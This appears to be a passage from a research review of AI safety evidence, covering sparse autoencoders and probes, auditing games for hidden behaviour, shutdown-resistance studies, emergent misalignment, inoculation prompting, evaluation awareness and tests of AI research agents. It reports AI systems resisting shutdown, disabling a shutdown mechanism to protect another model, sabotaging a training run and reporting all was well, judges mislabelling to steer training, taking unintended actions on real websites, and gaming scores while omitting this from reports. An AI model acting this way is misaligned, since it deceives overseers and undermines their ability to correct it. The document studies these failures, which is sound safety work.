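Researchers can also use a feature to steer a model, by strengthening the feature's direction in the model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making two Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept, and also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, all taken from the labels of SAE features. This should have favoured SAEs, because every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

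For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. An answer that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignored the question would therefore score zero.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
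|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than an SAE did. Counting words, which doesn't use the model at all, detected concepts about as well as the best-chosen features. Using labelled examples to choose features greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong or too shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the poor SAE results. However, better-chosen features did not improve steering. The linear probe was also excellent at detection and very poor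 at steering, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not be useful for changing the model's behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly overturned the steering result in May 2026 by labelling features differently. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For several of the sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but remained behind prompting. The features were chosen only because they matched a tag, yet they also changed what the model wrote about, which is good evidence that their labels were right.

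Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore shows what an SAE's best-understood features can do, but is weaker evidence about whether an SAE will have a good feature for a concept someone needs. They don't recommend the method for products, since they regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model. They think it is useful instead for checking what a feature means.

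### Searching for hidden behaviour

All these tasks began with a concept that the researchers could name, which an auditor looking for an unforeseen failure doesn't have. The best-known attempt to reproduce the auditor's situation is the hidden-goal experiment that Nanda's team admires, an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training, and three of the four teams of investigators found it.

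Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. Single agents won 13% of the time, and often lost because they became fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water.

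This is the strongest result in favour of interpretability as a means of discovery, but it comes from one artificial model, and Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all had further training to stop them from confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and one correct guess counted as success.

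The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool didn't need access to the model's internal activity. It gave the model the beginnings of many texts to continue outside the normal chat format, where the model might reveal what it would hide as an assistant. A second language model had to write these beginnings. When the agent had to write them itself, it usually didn't, and its success rate was no better than with conversation alone.

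SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model, but an SAE did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. Without special tools, the agent discovered the scepticism in only one of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it noticed features related to government and regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in eight attempts. However, two of the tools that did not use internal activity succeeded in 15. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have.

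Some of the failures came from how the agent used the evidence. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, its SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A stronger agent or an experienced person might have used the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model to have one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces, so problems that arise without such training may be harder to find.

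Results in such tests depend heavily on whether models conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. But the three sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing. In *AuditBench*, neither interpretability tools nor simpler methods solved the hardest cases, which were models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

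### Reading a model's reasoning

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a study of shutdown resistance, is the clearest case of simple methods explaining a worrying behaviour. The researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was confused, running 1,000 episodes of each version of the task. With the original instructions, Gemini complied in only 7% of episodes. The measure was strict, since Gemini had to go straight ahead and request the problem that would shut it down, and saving its answers first counted as a failure to comply.

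When the instructions warned Gemini about the shutdown and told it to comply, its compliance rate rose to 84%. In every remaining failure, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the problems or saving its progress. Once the instructions gave shutdown priority, Gemini always complied, even when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Given the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode, with 500 episodes each.

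The researchers also tested the original instructions with the shutdown moved to after Gemini had submitted its answers. Gemini complied every time. This change would have removed a conflict between the two instructions, but a strong drive to survive should still have caused resistance.

A commenter objected that the explanation missed the danger, because Gemini had worked out that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, and the same reasoning could make a more capable system resist control. Clear instructions might block this one action but leave many others available, which is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again. Someone replied that wanting to finish a particular task was enough to explain everything in the experiment, so there was no need to assume a more general tendency. Both explanations fit what Gemini did, but they lead to different predictions about models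 that pursue longer tasks.

Models other than OpenAI's Codex have also resisted clear instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* confirms, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, that small changes in wording affect resistance. Yet according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions raised resistance in xAI's Grok 4 from 93% to 97%. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI system it had worked well with. The team's prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task, so the conflict that explained the earlier behaviour is a less likely cause here.

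Relying on what models write also has problems. In 89% of the episodes where Gemini had a warning and failed to comply, it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the shutdown was real. Reading the chain of thought also stops being useful if a model learns to leave out its real reasons.

### Known targets and open searches

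These results suggest that SAEs are better at helping researchers notice something new than at detecting or changing something they can already describe. We would expect this because researchers with labelled examples can train a probe to find the direction that best separates those examples, whereas an SAE's features are fixed before anyone decides what to look for. Without labelled examples, researchers can't train a probe, but they can still look through an SAE's features for something unexpected.

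SAEs did lead to some useful discoveries. Smith and colleagues searched for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that then beat the SAEs. Another feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset. In a later check of a sample, the majority judgement of three language models differed from the dataset's label in a quarter of cases. Researchers have also used SAEs to discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

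The pattern has exceptions in both directions. SAEs have sometimes beaten simpler methods when the target was known, for instance at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found that SAE features beat ordinary activation vectors at matching material across formal proof languages, by 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the languages. Results were mixed on seven programming languages, and comparing the text directly worked better than SAE features every time. SAEs may do well when a target corresponds closely to a few features, as a mathematical concept might.

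The exceptions in open searches do more damage to the case for SAEs, because discovery is the main remaining argument for them. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same grammar errors with an ordinary classifier. Running such a classifier over a large amount of ordinary text could also have revealed a flaw in another dataset, where AI-written text tended to end with a full stop. In *AuditBench*, the best way to find hidden behaviour was to collect many varied samples of a model's writing. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate game in which investigators without access to internal activity could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

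The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the pattern, in which SAEs are most likely to be worth using when nobody knows what to look for. Even then, researchers should also try simpler searches. These experiments, like any planned test, cannot measure how well a tool finds a failure that nobody foresaw.

### The research behind probes and steering

When linear probes or steering vectors outperform SAEs, the result doesn't necessarily count against research aimed at understanding, because both methods depend on the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in their activity. Wu and colleagues trace this idea to 2013 work on how networks represent words. Linear probes are themselves an interpretability tool, older than SAEs and less resource-intensive. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed them in 2016 as a way to understand the middle layers of a network.

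Prompting, by contrast, relies on a model's training to follow instructions and draws little on interpretability. It was the most effective way to steer models in *AxBench* and to test the explanation for shutdown resistance. The comparisons therefore support the value of both kinds of research.

These experiments are more informative about what the next researcher should work on. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and the results so far support them. That is a reason to move researchers away from SAEs, but a much weaker reason to stop studying how models represent concepts. The history of probes suggests that such research can take a long time to become useful in practice. Anthropic described its improved, probe-based safeguard against help with weapons about ten years after Alain and Bengio's paper. But for most of that time there were no widely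 used chatbots to protect, so the next useful idea about how models work might reach a product much sooner.

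## Failures that surprised developers, and what helped

To study failures that nobody chose to test, researchers have to rely on cases where a model's behaviour surprised the people who built or studied it. Five such cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to ask whether anyone had described the failure beforehand, how it was discovered, what reduced it, and what kind of research produced the remedy.

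### Emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The researchers discovered by accident that the model had also become malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, and 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks.

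Alignment researchers had long worried that training could give a model goals nobody intended, and Nanda's 2021 overview included a version of this worry. But it was too general to point researchers to specific tests, such as asking a model about Nazis after training it to write bad code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI set out to explain the effect. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same result, so the cause was not specific to programming. Then they used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each of them, and kept the ten that most strongly influenced misbehaviour. One feature that stood out was active on quotations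 from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the corrupted models behave better.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it is first trained on. Villains are likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate villains' other behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they repeatedly found stories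 about villains and domination.

OpenAI's simplest remedy hardly depended on this explanation, and a developer who knew nothing about features might well have tried it first. Training the corrupted model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

The features were more useful as a warning, because the villain feature was already more active than usual when only 5% of the training examples were bad. OpenAI's ordinary test found no misalignment at that level, and first detected a problem at 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

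Wang and colleagues had used questions already known to provoke misalignment to find the features, and an auditor looking for an unknown failure would not have those questions. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the villain feature and three related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious, but the researchers did not test whether that person could have worked out which of the hundred features mattered.

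The project also uncovered a failure nobody was looking for. The team's standard questions were enough to reveal that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject.

### Inoculation prompting

Betley's original experiment included a control that suggested another possible remedy. In the control's training data, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model was trained on the same flawed answers but did not become malicious in the ordinary tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request already explained the bad code, so the examples did not imply bad intentions.

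In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a method that they think works for the same reason. They include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. In one simple test, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and often still used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that less surprising examples change a model less, so training on Spanish answers to requests for Spanish does little to make the model use Spanish elsewhere.

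Researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It almost eliminated the broader misbehaviour in three settings, although the models still learned the narrow habit in each, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four other problems in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from the same month. The problems included sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They found that the instructions that most strongly provoked the bad behaviour in the original model generally gave the best protection, which offers a way to choose an instruction in advance. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. But small changes in wording could weaken the method. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's answer was correct reduced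 sycophancy, while telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

These studies trained models on fixed sets of answers. In November 2025, Anthropic tested the remedy in conditions closer to how companies build their models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's real training. Models that learned to cheat on the tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training in ordinary chats removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. Anthropic has since started using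 this technique to train Claude.

Attempts to repeat the result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. When Jose and Stastny added such an instruction during training, their models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute got models to cheat consistently, but the cheating led to broader misalignment much less reliably (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In the worst run they list, misalignment averaged only about 15% across their tests. Inoculation did not clearly help, and in a later discussion they agreed that rates this low made it hard to conclude much either way.

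Dubiński and colleagues raise the more serious problem that misbehaviour may persist under conditions nobody tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The finished models seemed fine without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), but they often became misaligned again when given a harmless one, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", with rates of up to 31% depending on the prompt.

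Other remedies had a similar weakness. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as computer code, 22% were misaligned. Retraining afterwards on 10,000 good examples worked better, leaving only 0.41% of code-formatted answers misaligned.

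This is a real example of the danger Yudkowsky describes in his argument about patches, because the remaining failure is harder to detect than the original one. The danger may be smaller in Anthropic's training, where models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. With the inoculation instruction present, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on examples that included reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither condition eliminated misalignment, and the researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

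Even with these limits, inoculation prompting is the best example here of research into how models learn leading to a defence against an unforeseen failure. The first papers on the method appeared about eight months after the discovery of the problem. Neither group needed to examine a model's internal activity to develop it. Their experiments belong in Pasteur's box because the researchers had unwanted behaviours in mind but also tested their explanation on harmless traits, such as writing in Spanish or in capital letters.

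### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but sycophancy should not have surprised anyone, because the risk was already known. Wichers and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on models that agree too readily with their users, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Yet in April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that its behaviour became a news story. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

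OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was weak evidence of safety, because people often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model can do better. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but their concern was mostly about its tone, and OpenAI released it anyway. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the tests over those impressions.

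After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. Neither step required any research. A test specifically for sycophancy might have prevented the release, as might a rule that testers' worries, even when unexplained, were enough to delay it.

The case shows that a failure can be on researchers' lists for years without anyone applying a defence. Someone who wants to help with such failures could do more by improving a company's release process than by doing either kind of research.

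### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year had the opposite problem, a test result that was suspiciously good. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes 100 honeypot prompts on which the model never misbehaved. But in more than 80% of its answers, the model remarked that the situation looked like a test. Because these remarks were in the answers themselves, noticing the problem didn't require interpretability.

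The general danger was familiar too, because Nanda's 2021 overview had included systems that hide their real goals. Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4.5 need not have been hiding anything, because recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. But researchers did not know how much of the improvement in its behaviour depended on recognising tests.

To find out, Anthropic tried to suppress the recognition with 14 different steering vectors. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Researchers made the other four more simply, by taking the model's internal activity on a sentence such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting its activity on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

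All 14 steering attempts made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised misbehaviour to between 8% and 9%, while most of the others produced rates of 1% to 5% or had no effect, so the roughly 8% that Nanda's team quotes is the highest of 14 results. As a check, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved.

The true rate could be higher, because steering was only a partial correction, or lower, because steering can damage a model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. In a later Anthropic experiment on the original blackmail scenario, suppressing evaluation awareness similarly raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to about 7%.

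Sonnet 4.5 had improved on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, though by less than its original scores suggested. Even at 8% to 9%, its rate of misbehaviour was slightly lower than Sonnet 4's, which was about 11% on the same prompts. Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent on a test of research sabotage, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, and left it at zero on a test about financial crime.

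Interpretability gave Anthropic an estimate it could not have got from reading answers alone. It is less clear how much SAEs contributed, since the simpler subtraction also worked. In a wider audit, one vector from each method stood out for bringing back several kinds of misbehaviour. SAEs made a more distinctive contribution by helping to explain why the scores had improved. The "fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active on honeypots during training, which suggests that growing recognition of honeypots was part of the reason.

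Steering corrected the measurement, but it did not stop models from recognising tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results from its blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon afterwards, because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

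### New failures after the blackmail tests

By 2026, Anthropic's newer models had almost stopped blackmailing people in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for other ways AI agents might fail. They imagined situations where a failure would do harm, turned them into simulated workplaces, and used Petri to run them on models from six companies. They read the transcripts and picked out the most convincing examples of misbehaviour.

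In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent, and its manager overrules it. In the main example, Gemini replaced a required file with one full of zeros. The training run appeared to succeed but did not make the intended change, and Gemini reported that all was well. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 runs. Only one of the other 11 models concealed anything, in a single run. Several others interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

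Another scenario involves the founder of a failing company who has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records to help him in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders about a misleading safety claim, so it gave the evidence to a frightened junior colleague and helped her word a public question. The researchers could not measure this kind of coaching automatically and counted only leaks by the models themselves, which happened in at most three of 20 runs for any model.

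The researchers found the remaining failure by chance. While reviewing transcripts from other audits, they noticed that a Claude model judging another Claude model sometimes gave the wrong verdict. They then tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct answer was always no. The judge was also told that developers would use that answer to train future models not to refuse.

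Under these conditions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so the models must have been responding to how the labels would be used.

Lynch and colleagues found two remedies by changing the instructions and measuring the effect. With a stricter definition of following instructions, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 7%, but it usually gave no usable label, mostly because it refused. Anthropic's rules for Claude allow it to refuse openly. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time. When the instructions kept the original definition but added an official option to decline, errors fell to between 4% and 27%, depending on the Claude model. Lynch and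 colleagues did not test any remedy for the other three failures.

The results offer little support for Yudkowsky's argument, which would predict that new failures appeared because Anthropic had blocked blackmail. The worst covert sabotage came from a Google model, and most Claude models rarely tampered with the founder's records. We would expect this if Anthropic's broader training had carried over to new situations.

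The mislabelling raises a greater concern about that training. Anthropic had taught at least four of the five Claude judges to reason about ethical principles, and the judges gave false labels to protect behaviour they considered right. A broad remedy for one failure might therefore have contributed to another. However, the researchers did not compare these judges with Claude models that lacked the training, and they chose transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend. Other companies' models had much lower error rates, but they might not be honest about causes that they favour.

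The same caution applies to all the rates in the study, because Lynch and colleagues revised each scenario until some model misbehaved. The rates are evidence that a failure can recur, but they don't measure how common it would be in ordinary use or which company's models are safest.

### Unintended actions and unmentioned obstacles

Some failures have happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

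In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* attributes most of them to the model working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The company considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

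That remedy works whatever the reason for the model's behaviour, so nobody had to understand the cause first. But it protects only evaluations, and a company cannot apply it when customers want an agent to use the web. It may also make tests less realistic, and so easier for a model to recognise.

The following month, OpenAI reported a smaller problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than the previous model. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Here a targeted test caught a failure its designers already had in mind, and a simple targeted fix helped. A lot of successful safety work probably happens this way, although it seldom attracts much attention.

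### Deciding whether a failure was foreseen

How many of these failures count as foreseen depends on how specific a prediction must be. All of them fit the four broad categories of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, but so would almost any other failure. Nobody had predicted that a model would send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and if predictions must be that specific, almost every failure is unforeseen. A count of how many AI incidents appeared on earlier lists of risks could therefore be high or low depending only on whether the chosen list had broad or narrow entries.

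A more useful standard is whether a developer would have known what to test from the earlier description. Sycophancy clearly meets this standard, as do the omissions that OpenAI's tests detected. So does sabotage of AI research, because researchers had already written about agents that might interfere with a laboratory's work. Emergent misalignment does not, because a general fear of unintended goals would not have led anyone to the experiment that revealed it.

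The mislabelling was a new form of a known kind of failure. Researchers had already described how a model might mislead its developers to protect its goals from training, and a test of that idea could have been extended to models that judge other models. Preparing for known kinds of failure would have helped with the mislabelling, but probably not with emergent misalignment.

A fair count of surprising failures would use a list of expected failures written before the incidents and specific enough that a failure could fall outside it. Even then, it would cover only failures that someone had noticed and made public. Developers are more likely to publish a case when they can explain it or have found something that helps, so published cases make remedies look more successful than they are. This selection also favours research aimed at understanding, because a failure with an interesting explanation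 makes a better paper.

The selection is also biased in the other direction. When an existing test catches a familiar problem before release and an engineer fixes it in an afternoon, the company may never mention it, so targeted mitigation probably has many successes that outsiders cannot count. These five cases can therefore show only which kinds of work have helped in practice, and we cannot use them to estimate the worked model's n, the share of danger that comes from named threats.

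| Failure | Described well enough to test for? | How it came to light | What helped | Where the remedy came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | No | By accident, in an experiment with insecure code | Retraining on good examples; inoculation prompting | Simple retraining; research on how models generalise |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Yes | Users complained after release | New instructions, then a return to the old version | Ordinary engineering |
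| Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, though not how far it would distort the scores | The model said it was being tested | Steering partly corrected the measurement; awareness itself continued | Interpretability, including simple methods |
| Covert sabotage, help with fraud, coaching a whistleblower | Mostly | Researchers searched for failures in simulations | No remedy tested | – |
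| Mislabelling by AI judges | Partly | By chance, while researchers read other transcripts | A stricter definition; an option to decline | Trying different instructions |
| Unintended actions on real websites | In outline | Anthropic investigated; in one case about two months late | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Restricting what the model can reach |
| Unmentioned obstacles in GPT-6.2 | Yes | OpenAI's alignment tests | Extra instructions | Targeted mitigation |

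## Tests of AI systems that do research

Lynch and colleagues reduced false labels by trying different instructions and measuring the effect, and an AI agent could do most of that work. Agents already do similar jobs, such as searching the 56 models in *AuditBench* for hidden behaviour. If agents will soon do much more alignment research cheaply, people should concentrate on what agents do badly or on making them more useful.

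According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

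Agents did much better at training-run checks than at complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of the coding tasks. Programmers can usually test such code by running it, so a task can have a clear test and still be hard for agents.

The agents mostly carry out people's plans. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of their activity in OpenAI's September data. In November, researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

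Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

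### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether an agent could complete a whole project alone, which company data cannot show. It asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither tested model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models), no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

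Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Sol's method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when they adjusted for this and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

This task had a clear score, and both models abused it by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

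Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still did not match its performance, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but did not mention this in its report. The test covers only one invention, so it cannot show how often agents would fail at others.

A simpler task produced a similar mixture of skill and cheating. Three models tried to reduce the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable was the best both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in its specification.

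### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was whether researchers can control personas, the characters a language model can take on. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for GPUs.

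The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed the serious ones in with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

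The AI reviewers spotted many flaws, which is encouraging because a reliable reviewer could help train better researchers. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

The personas agent produced one result that its human reviewer found potentially interesting. It trained a model on only the style of misaligned answers, and the model did not develop the broad misbehaviour seen in emergent misalignment. An AI reviewer objected that training on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful actions was "close to definitional". A score could not have settled whether the result was a discovery or simply true by definition.

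Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments. They dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. This may be because they had no single metric to improve.

The study is small, with only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had to answer in days, but lack of time was not the agents' only limitation, since they left so much of their budget unused. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Results like these may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

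### Alignment problems with a score

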